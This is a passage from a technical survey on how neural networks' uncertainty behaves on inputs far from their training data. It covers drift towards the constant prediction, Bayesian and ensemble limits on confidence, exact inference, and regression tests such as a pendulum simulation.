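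As pictures of the digit 6 were rotated further, and as more noise was added to pictures of automobiles, the class probabilities moved towards the class frequencies. These frequencies are nearly equal in both datasets, so confidence fell and entropy rose. Networks trained on the same pictures with the regression loss predicted larger variances, which rules out the simple alternative explanation that every output shrinks towards zero.

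The main experiments used eight training sets.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Other photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17, living things | Different subtypes of the same classes |
| Non-living-26, objects | Different subtypes of the same classes |
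| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish its examples from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that the test examples come from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant prediction. This distance generally fell as the OOD score rose. The trend appeared with three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

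The OOD score measures how easy it is to tell two collections apart, which is different from the distance between them. Kang and colleagues point out that a collection of one recognisable part of the training data would have a high score although nothing in it is new. The score also cannot exceed 1, so it cannot rank collections that are all perfectly distinguishable. The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their errors even on familiar data, so this selection favours predictions close to the constant.

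### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers of the network. Ordinary inputs produce features that line up with the few directions that the next layer's weights respond to strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie more outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, and the output comes to depend mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. They also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the best constant.

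A two-class classifier shows the effect on confidence. Suppose the gap between its logits is 4s + b, where s is the signal strength and b is the bias. If the classes are equally common, b is about zero, and the confidence is 0.98 with a full signal (s = 1), 0.73 with a signal of 0.25 and 0.5 with no signal. If the first class is four times as common as the second, a bias of ln 4, or about 1.39, reproduces the class frequencies, and the confidence with no signal is 0.8.

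The theory behind this is incomplete. Kang and colleagues proved that in sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks, under idealised training, only features close to one direction in each layer produce a large output. Their measurements support the hypothesis that the features of unfamiliar inputs are not close to that direction, but they did not prove it. Their analysis of the bias also assumes that the training examples nearest to the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the rest. Finally, the theory assumes that every input has a norm of at most 1, so it does not cover the infinite rays in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

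Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already reached a similar explanation for classifiers. They write the logit of class i, leaving out the bias, as

zᵢ = |wᵢ| · |h| · cos θᵢ

Here h is the list of features in the last hidden layer, wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, the bars denote length, and θᵢ is the angle between the two lists. The length |h| measures how strongly the input shows the features that distinguish the training classes, and the largest cosine measures how familiar the combination of features is. In their experiments, unfamiliar pictures tended to have shorter feature lists, less familiar combinations, or both. A shorter feature list shrinks all the logits by the same factor, as a higher temperature does.

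Pearce and colleagues tested whether a network filters out unfamiliar inputs by training a classifier on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black and white pixels, then giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained shapes reminiscent of the digit the network predicted. The sample covered only a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns. A random sample can show how a network usually treats noise, but it cannot rule out the rare, confidently labelled images that a deliberate search finds.

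### Where the drift fails

Adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to cause errors, are a clear exception. For a digit classifier, Kang and colleagues found that such images had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, yet their predictions were further from the best constant. Their features were also larger. A likely reason is that the calculated changes align the features more closely with the network's weights.

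Accidental changes can have the same effect. In networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, blurring the face moved the predictions towards the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, raised the predicted ages and moved them away from the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

The most common failure in ordinary image tests may be an unfamiliar picture that produces familiar features, like the dog that overlapped with the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this contributes to detection errors. They trained networks on five image collections in turn, treated the other four as OOD, and compared two scores. The average AUROC was 0.884 for entropy and 0.926 for an estimate of how common the last-layer features were in training. They attribute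 the 0.042 difference to overlapping training classes and to inputs that get confident softmax outputs despite having unusual features. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap to a perfect score of 1, to unfamiliar inputs whose features coincide with those of training images. The 0.074 is an upper estimate because it also includes any errors in the density estimate.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to a new task had far fewer of these failures, and entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.995. But the datasets in that test, including satellite images, flowers and pets, hardly resemble each other.

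### How both results can be true

Scaling an input and changing its content affect the features differently. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies every feature and logit by 10, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. With biases, this is nearly true for large inputs. In the formula above, scaling increases |h| and leaves the angles about the same. Replacing a photograph with a sketch keeps the pixel values within their range but usually weakens the features that the network relies on. Unfamiliar content of this kind tends to reduce |h| or the largest cosine.

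Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional plots of confidence have misled the field. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to multiply an example by a large number, but doing this to an image makes the same object brighter. A classifier that becomes more confident about a brighter 7 is not making a mistake, and they ask whether such an image should count as out-of-distribution at all.

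Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results by restricting the claim of runaway growth to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They give three reasons why the outputs of other networks may settle on a constant: a softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation layers limit the features, and when distant inputs have many dimensions, the output depends on little but the biases.

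The limit on probabilities does not explain the drift, because a confidence of 1 is also within the limit, and the logits behind it can keep growing. During use, batch normalisation rescales features with fixed numbers stored from training. This makes it a linear operation, so Hein and colleagues' argument still applies. Layer normalisation removes most of the effect of the input's size, because for each input it subtracts the average of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation. Signals of 1, 2 and 3 and signals of 100, 200 and 300 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Kang and colleagues found shrinking features in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, so normalisation cannot be the main cause of the drift.

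Layer normalisation stops runaway growth, at least in theory. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves this for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. One layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the average prediction, taken over random starting weights, within a fixed limit for every possible input. The paper also proves that without layer normalisation, some training sets cause a fully connected ReLU network's predictions to grow without limit.

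Real networks of ordinary width also behaved this way. On simple curves, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training data, networks with layer normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 31 per cent for those without it. On proteins of familiar size, the two kinds performed almost equally well.

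Limiting a network's output does not ensure high uncertainty far from the training data. If the gap between two logits levels off at 7, the confidence stays at 0.999 however much farther the input moves from the data. Ziomek and colleagues also note that a stable prediction can be wrong, for example when the true relation continues in a straight line.

Their analysis offers another way to connect the two results. In very wide ReLU networks with many input dimensions, the function that determines the predictions is nearly constant until the inputs become large. Such a network would then give almost the same prediction for most unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size, but its outputs could still grow without bound as inputs became much larger.

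The table sets out what a practitioner should expect from a network without special measures.

| Setting | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|
| Classifier, numerical input without a limit, no layer normalisation | Confidence rises towards 1 |
| Regression, numerical input without a limit, no layer normalisation | Mean and log variance continue in straight lines |
| Either, with layer normalisation | Output levels off, possibly at a confident value |
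| Pictures or text with blur, noise or an unfamiliar style | Prediction usually moves towards the training average |
| Unfamiliar object that shares features with a known class | High confidence in that class |
| Input designed to mislead the network | High confidence in a wrong class |

The cases caused by scale are the easiest to catch, because a program can compare each number with its range in the training data before the network runs. Pearce and colleagues call a check on pixel values trivial. A range check would catch a pixel value of 8 or a date twenty years after the last training example. It would miss a sketch, a dog shown to a classifier of cats, or an adversarial image, because their pixel values are all within the usual range.

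### When the constant misleads

A network that drifts towards the best constant prediction becomes uncertain only if that prediction is uncertain. Suppose 1 per cent of the scans in a screening programme show a disease. The best constant prediction is then "healthy" with a confidence of 0.99 and an entropy of only 0.056 nats. If a new type of scanner produces images that the network cannot interpret, drift towards this prediction would make it classify nearly everyone as healthy, and neither confidence nor entropy would reveal a problem.

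The constant is also optimal only for the training data. If the new scanner is in a specialist clinic where 30 per cent of patients have the disease, predicting 1 per cent for everyone gives an average log loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for predicting 30 per cent. In regression, a network trained on the prices of flats may predict the average price and overall variance of flats for a castle, and the true price could lie far outside the range these imply.

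If a regression network outputs no variance, the drift gives no warning. An age estimator trained with squared error would assign the average age of the training set to a face it cannot read. Rocha and colleagues consider such a result more dangerous in some respects than runaway growth, because a plausible value in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion. Someone who sees a predicted age of 35 is less likely to check the input than someone who sees a predicted age of 400.

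What a system does with unfamiliar inputs depends on how it turns predictions into decisions. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An ordinary classifier that always chose its most probable class almost never declined, however unfamiliar the pictures were, because declining was never the correct label in training. They also trained a network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, the best prediction that ignores the picture is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points for every label and 0 for declining, so declining has the highest predicted score. As the pictures became less familiar, this network declined more often and earned more points than the classifier.

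The classifier could have done better with a threshold. Under these rules, an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds 0.8, so a user could reject every prediction with a lower confidence. Kang and colleagues included such a system as an ideal for comparison. They fitted its temperature on labelled examples of the shifted pictures to make its probabilities reliable enough for the threshold. A developer who does not know what shift to expect will not have those examples.

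## Whether averaging over models restores uncertainty far from the data

Along almost every ray from the origin, the probability that a single ReLU classifier assigns to one class approaches 1. Averaging the predictions of several classifiers can preserve uncertainty there if their probabilities approach 1 for different classes, which depends on the method used to produce the classifiers.

### A ceiling on confidence

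Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed ReLU classifiers with two classes whose weights follow a bell curve, such as the one from the Laplace approximation. In the cheapest version, only the last layer's weights vary. Let φ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an input, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights. The gap between the two logits then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. A standard approximation to the averaged probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where

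z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the logit gap of a single network with the mean weights. Far out along a ray, it grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the denominator, and their ratio settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit of the confidence is at most

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. A similar bound holds when the weights of every layer vary.

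Suppose the only feature is the input x, and its weight has a mean of 2. The table gives the confidence of a single network with a weight of 2 and of averages over weights with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The last column is for an extension described below.

| Input x | Single network | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 1, with cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
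| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

At a very large x, a classifier with a positive weight gives the first class a probability close to 1, and one with a negative weight gives it a probability close to 0. The averaged probability therefore approaches the share of the bell curve above zero, which is 0.977 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.691 for a standard deviation of 4. The formula's value of 0.96 for a standard deviation of 1 is slightly too low.

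In the example, the averaged confidence has a ceiling but still increases with x, so, as with temperature scaling, it ranks inputs in the wrong order. Mutual information gives a better order, since it is zero at x = 0, where every classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and as x grows it approaches 0.11 nats for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.62 for a standard deviation of 4. Networks with hidden layers can also do better than this example. In a two-dimensional test by Kristiadi and colleagues, confidence was high near the training points and lower elsewhere.

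The bound can be too loose to be useful. For 100 independent weights, each with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, ‖μ‖ is 20 and the bound is above 0.99999.

The ceiling on confidence also depends on the variance of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence falls as this variance increases, and that a variance near zero recovers the single network's predictions. But a wide prior also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, so they chose the variance by balancing the log loss on ordinary validation data against the entropy on images of random noise. Some of the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from tuning on artificial examples of such inputs.

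### From a ceiling to an even split

The averaged confidence stays above one half because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit gap grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) corrects this by adding a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This function is the sum of infinitely many ReLU units, placed at regular intervals along each axis, so more of them switch on as the input moves outwards. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and z shrinks towards zero. In the last column of the table, the added variance is 0.01x³.

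Kristiadi and colleagues proved, under approximations similar to the one above, that the confidence of the extended network tends to 1/C for any number of classes C. The added variance is negligible near the origin, so a developer can centre the data there and add the function to a trained network without changing its ordinary predictions much.

A function of the raw input adds little uncertainty for unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness, because they are no further from the origin than familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added random functions of the hidden layers' features. The table gives the false positive rate (%) of detectors with a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. Lower is better.

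| Training data | Single network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| House numbers | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 63.0 |

The extension did best on all four, but a rate of 63 per cent on CIFAR-100 is poor. Its figures also come from a version tuned on synthetic noise images. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned it on ordinary images alone, the rate for CIFAR-10 was 29.6 per cent, almost the same as without the extension. The guarantee about the limit holds with either tuning, so it is a weak guide to performance on real unfamiliar images.

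### Scores that stop changing

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Know Your Limits*. They studied any finite set of ReLU classifiers, such as the members of a deep ensemble or several passes with dropout. They proved that as a single input feature grows without limit, the confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information all converge to fixed values.

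The proof extends the argument about rays. Each network eventually stays in one region, where its logits are linear. If every logit there depends on the growing feature, all of them go to plus or minus infinity and the softmax output stops changing. Once every network's output has stopped changing, so has any measure computed from those outputs. The assumption that every logit depends on the feature can fail, for instance when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. It failed at about 6 per cent of the plotted points in one of the paper's two-dimensional examples.

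Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because they extend a fixed level of uncertainty to regions without data. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because that level could be high. For example, if five networks each become certain of one of two classes far from the data, the average probability of each class is the share of networks that predict it.

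| Vote | Confidence | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An ensemble would mark an input as uncertain if its networks disagreed about it, but would give no warning if they agreed, however far the input was from the data. Networks that learned the same trend at the edge of the data are likely to agree. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level of uncertainty depends on how diverse the networks are. In their tests on two interlocking half-moons of points, an ordinary ensemble had large regions of constant certainty. An anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior, had fewer.

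Ulmer and Cinà's theorem is compatible with the ceiling on confidence. A bell curve over weights represents infinitely many networks, and there are nearly always some that predict the other class, which keeps the averaged confidence below 1. With only five networks, all of them may predict the same class. The ceiling also concerns two classes and the scaling of all features together, while the theorem allows any number of classes and scales one feature. In both settings, the uncertainty settles at a constant. The extension with the cubic term avoids this because no finite set of ReLU networks can represent it.

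### Exact inference follows the prior

These methods only approximate the Bayesian posterior, so a better approximation might restore uncertainty far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) tested this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* by removing the approximation. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the type of unit and the prior over the weights. For regression, its posterior has an exact formula.

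They compared several kinds of network on inputs from two clusters in the plane. Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the squared-exponential one, and their uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. The uncertainty of networks with ReLU units did not follow the data in this way. The ReLU kernel does not depend only on the distance between inputs, and its prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so the uncertainty at an input depends partly on where the origin is.

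Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe had already found that networks of ordinary width behave similarly, in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally demanding sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior than the usual approximations.

D'Angelo and Henning use a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, to explain the problem. The two give different predictions for every input. If g is true, enough data from a small region will rule out h. The posterior then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the data. Bayes' rule was applied correctly, but, as with the linear kernel, the prior contained too few functions for any disagreement to remain.

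They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per pair. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, which shows that the two ranges overlap but not how often a detector would fail.

High uncertainty far from the training data can also conflict with accuracy. When the true function was periodic, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, and it fit the training data better. A developer who chose the kernel by fit would therefore pick the periodic one, whose uncertainty does not rise outside the training data.

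### Gaps between clusters

A good measure of uncertainty should also be high in the gaps between clusters of training data. Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation, gives each weight its own independent bell curve and adjusts the curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) found that it did well on standard regression tests but could fail catastrophically when the test inputs came from a gap in the training data.

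*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and under certain conditions, the variance of the function at an input between two points cannot exceed the sum of its variances at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters, it can be at most 0.14 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. In tests with five-dimensional inputs, mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout often gave lower uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

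The approximation causes this problem. The exact posterior of the matching Gaussian process was uncertain in the gap, and *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) notes that HMC does not have the problem either. Exact inference with ReLU units can therefore be uncertain in a gap between clusters, even though its uncertainty is generally a poor guide to distance from the data.

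Researchers disagree about whether the limitation matters for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with more hidden layers can represent any pattern of means and standard deviations under mean-field inference. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) cites this result as grounds for optimism. In its experiments, networks with three hidden layers of 100 units showed clear uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the argument but adds that the researchers tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find a good balance between the prior and the data. Foong and colleagues' own deeper networks still underestimated the uncertainty, so a network that can represent the right uncertainty may not learn it in training.

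### When a better posterior predicts worse

More faithful Bayesian averaging can reduce accuracy. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, 2021) found that when the distribution of inputs changed, averaging networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave lower accuracy than a single ordinarily trained network. They traced this to linear dependencies among the input features, which leave some combinations of weights undetermined by the training data.

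The simplest case is a feature that never varies in the training data. Suppose 100 pixels at the edge of every training image are black, with a value of 0. The weights attached to them don't affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights to zero, because only the penalty acts on them.

Suppose a new camera gives each of these pixels a value of 0.5, and the rest of the image produces a logit gap of 3. The edge pixels don't affect the ordinary network's output, so its confidence is 0.95. If the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1, the edge pixels add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the logit gap of each sampled network. By the approximation above, the averaged confidence falls to 0.71. The predicted class stays the same in this linear classifier, but it can change in a deep network, where the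 noise passes through further layers.

As is usually expected, the averaged network became more uncertain in a direction without data. This added uncertainty is justified if the edge pixels matter, but only makes the predictions worse if they are irrelevant. The training data cannot show whether they matter, so that assumption has to come from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed new priors that made the averaged networks more robust to many kinds of shift.

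### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a general argument on this kind of ignorance. His main example has two regions, which can be represented by two coins. Coin A is fair, and every training example is a toss of coin A. Coin B is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and nobody has tossed it. A model must predict the first toss of coin B.

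As with the earlier coin of this type, all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about coin B are mutual information, so the standard measure counts them as epistemic. A common definition calls uncertainty epistemic if more training data would remove it. Even a million more tosses of coin A would not reduce the uncertainty about coin B, though one toss of coin B would remove it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition if "more training data" means more data from the same source.

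He therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds, according to what would remove it. The table shows these kinds for a noisier version, in which coin B lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Amount for the next toss of coin B, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | 0.325 |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More tosses of coin A | 0 |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Tosses of coin B | 0.368 |

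On average, one toss of coin B cuts the 0.368 nats to 0.146, and a second to 0.083. If a small share of the training data comes from coin B, more training data will eventually help, but slowly. If one training toss in a thousand is of coin B, then by Young's bound at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains after 780 training tosses.

One objection is that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that "reducible" means reducible by some data, perhaps of another kind. Young replies that this concedes his point, because reducibility then depends on which data a developer can collect. He adds that many systems rely on the literal definition in practice. For example, an active-learning system may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, which would waste money in the case of coin B.

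Data from the usual source can even increase the epistemic part. Young gives an exact formula for the value of an observation Z:

reduction in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The epistemic part of the uncertainty about an outcome Y is the mutual information between Y and an unknown fact J, given the data so far. New data can increase it. Suppose J and Y are independent fair coin tosses, and an observation Z shows only whether they match. Before Z is observed, learning J would not help to predict Y, so all the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. Afterwards, learning J would determine Y, so all of it is epistemic. The total stays at 0.693 nats. In a simulation with a Gaussian process, the epistemic part at an input outside the data rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32.

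This behaviour makes a limited test possible. If data from the usual source cannot distinguish the competing hypotheses, the epistemic part of the uncertainty at the distant input cannot fall on average as such data accumulate. A significant fall therefore shows that the data can distinguish them. In simulations, the test was correct in all ten runs where the data could distinguish the hypotheses and all ten where they could not. However, it requires a known prior, and a flat curve is inconclusive because the uncertainty might be falling very slowly.

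### What ensemble disagreement reflects

A faithful ensemble for the noisier coin B would contain equal numbers of networks that predict 0.1 and 0.9. Its mutual information would be 0.368 nats, the correct value. Young proves that training can remove this disagreement. The theorem concerns networks trained across many versions of a problem, here with the type of coin B drawn afresh each time:

1. The average log loss has a single best solution, the Bayesian prediction, which is 0.5 for coin B.
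2. With enough training, every network approaches this solution, whatever its random starting weights.
3. Networks that make the same predictions do not disagree, so the mutual information of the ensemble tends to zero.
4. The true epistemic uncertainty depends only on the problem, so it stays at 0.368 nats.

In Young's experiment, ensembles of eight small networks had an average disagreement of 0.231 nats near the start of training. After 3,000 times as much training, the disagreement had fallen to 0.00035 nats, while the true value was 0.368 nats throughout. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights and was no more informative than the later agreement.

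The final networks are not overconfident, because they give coin B a probability of 0.5, which is the best available prediction. Their total entropy is correctly at its maximum, and they pass any calibration test, because half of all such coins land heads. The mistake is in how that entropy is split, which counts uncertainty from ignorance as uncertainty from chance.

An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset, which may leave its outputs elsewhere undetermined. Young analyses this case for linear models with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training predictions. In all other directions they keep their random starting values, so the variance of the ensemble at an input x is

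α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the data. If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the reported uncertainty without any change in the data. Simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent.

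This result is less damaging than the collapse because the factor is the same for every input. The ensemble still ranks inputs correctly, so its AUROC would not fall, and only the size of the reported uncertainty is arbitrary. The proof covers linear models. Real ensembles use nonlinear networks and limited training, so they may fall anywhere between the two cases.

### Predictors that learn from examples in their input

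TabPFN, which makes predictions for tabular data, is the type of model that Young's collapse theorem covers. Its developers trained it on many synthetic datasets. A user includes a new dataset in the input, and TabPFN predicts further labels without changing its weights. It outputs a predictive distribution but does not split the uncertainty into components.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate how much of TabPFN's uncertainty is epistemic. They feed TabPFN the examples one at a time and record how much its prediction for a given input changes at each step. Large changes late in the sequence indicate high epistemic uncertainty. In a simple test with one feature, this estimate was highest outside the range of the examples. When they removed a range of inputs from seven kinds of synthetic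 data, the estimate clearly reflected the gap in six.

Two further tests, on half-moons and spirals in the plane, gave a different result. Far from the examples, TabPFN's predictions returned to nearly an even split, so total uncertainty was high, as it should be, but the method classified almost all of it as aleatoric rather than epistemic. The coin example suggests that this happens when the prediction stays at an even split however many examples arrive, because the method estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the prediction moves.

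Fortini and colleagues see a possible benefit for automated searches, such as those for new molecules, which might otherwise seek out high uncertainty in regions where candidates are unstable or toxic. Total entropy is the better measure here for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models become more complex, in networks ranging from simple ones to ResNets and Vision Transformers. He suggests that a large network acts as an ensemble of smaller ones, which would make an ensemble of large networks an ensemble of ensembles.

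An average of several networks varies less than the individual networks do. If small networks give an input probabilities that scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their mutual information is about 0.08 nats. If each member of a new ensemble is the average of 25 such networks, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 and the mutual information to about 0.003. The averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy has not changed, but nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric, even though the averaging added no information about the input.

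Kirsch demonstrated this collapse with explicit ensembles of ensembles. He also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into diverse sub-models, which supports his explanation. A mutual information threshold chosen for a small network may therefore miss unfamiliar inputs if a developer reuses it with a larger network.

### Regression tests that vary the distance

The theorems mostly concern classifiers and limits. Experiments with simulated physics can measure how uncertainty grows at moderate distances from the training data, because the correct answer is known everywhere. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to estimate the strength of gravity from measurements of a pendulum's mass, length and swing angle, and ten timings of its period. The 90,000 training examples covered gravity from 5 to 15 metres per second squared and lengths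 from 0.2 to 0.8 metres.

When gravity rose above 15, the networks' estimates stayed near the top of the training range. The epistemic uncertainty of deep ensembles and of Bayesian networks with variational inference rose, but far less than the errors. In an easier test, only the length left its training range. The table gives the miscalibration of the predicted intervals, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

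| Method | Length 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | Length 0.8–1.2 m | Length 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Variational inference | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Dropout had the best calibration within the training range and the worst outside it. Training had reduced the dropout rate to below 0.0001 in every layer, so repeated passes nearly always gave identical outputs and the epistemic uncertainty was usually zero. A low rate made sense inside the training range because there was so much data and the task was so simple. But the same rate applied everywhere, so the method could not become less certain outside that range.

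*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. It tests an ensemble of 40 small networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. Within the training range, the Gaussian process had about a twentieth of the ensemble's error. Outside it, the two were similarly accurate, and the ensemble had the best log loss of all the methods in both test cases. With this kernel, the Gaussian process's uncertainty is sure to rise with distance from the training data, but not necessarily by the right amount.

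### Which claims hold for which method

Averaging helps in some of these settings, but none of the methods gives a general guarantee that uncertainty will match the error far from the data. The table lists the narrower claims that the evidence supports.

| Method | Behaviour away from the training data |
|---|---|
| Bell curve over the weights of a two-class ReLU network, including Laplace | Confidence has a limit below 1, which depends on the prior and can be close to 1 |
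| The same with the cubic term | Confidence tends to an even split as inputs grow without limit |
| Deep ensemble of ReLU classifiers | Uncertainty settles at a fixed level, high only if the networks favour different classes |
| Deep ensemble in regression | Uncertainty rose in the pendulum test, but could fall far short of the error |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often too confident in gaps, and nearly blind to distance if the dropout rate is very low |
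| Mean-field inference, one hidden layer | Uncertainty in a gap can be limited by its level at the edges |
| Exact inference | Uncertainty follows the prior, and rises with distance only if the prior makes distant values unpredictable |
| TabPFN | Total uncertainty can be high while the estimated epistemic part is low |

An ensemble can correctly rank unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain than familiar ones even when the size of its uncertainty is arbitrary. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to detect unfamiliar inputs, but one who uses the predicted variance to set a safety margin also needs the size to be right. In the pendulum test, getting the size right would have required examples from outside the training range.

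## Networks built or trained to register distance

Some developers build a single network so that its uncertainty depends on an input's distance from the training data. Others train the network to give low confidence on artificial or unrelated inputs. Both methods change the network itself, whereas averaging several networks does not change how each one behaves far from the training data.

### Feature collapse

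The earlier layers of a classifier turn an input into a list of features, and the output layer turns the features into probabilities. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can serve as a distance-aware output layer, because its variance rises with distance from the training examples. But it measures distance between features, not between inputs. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, no output layer can distinguish them. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

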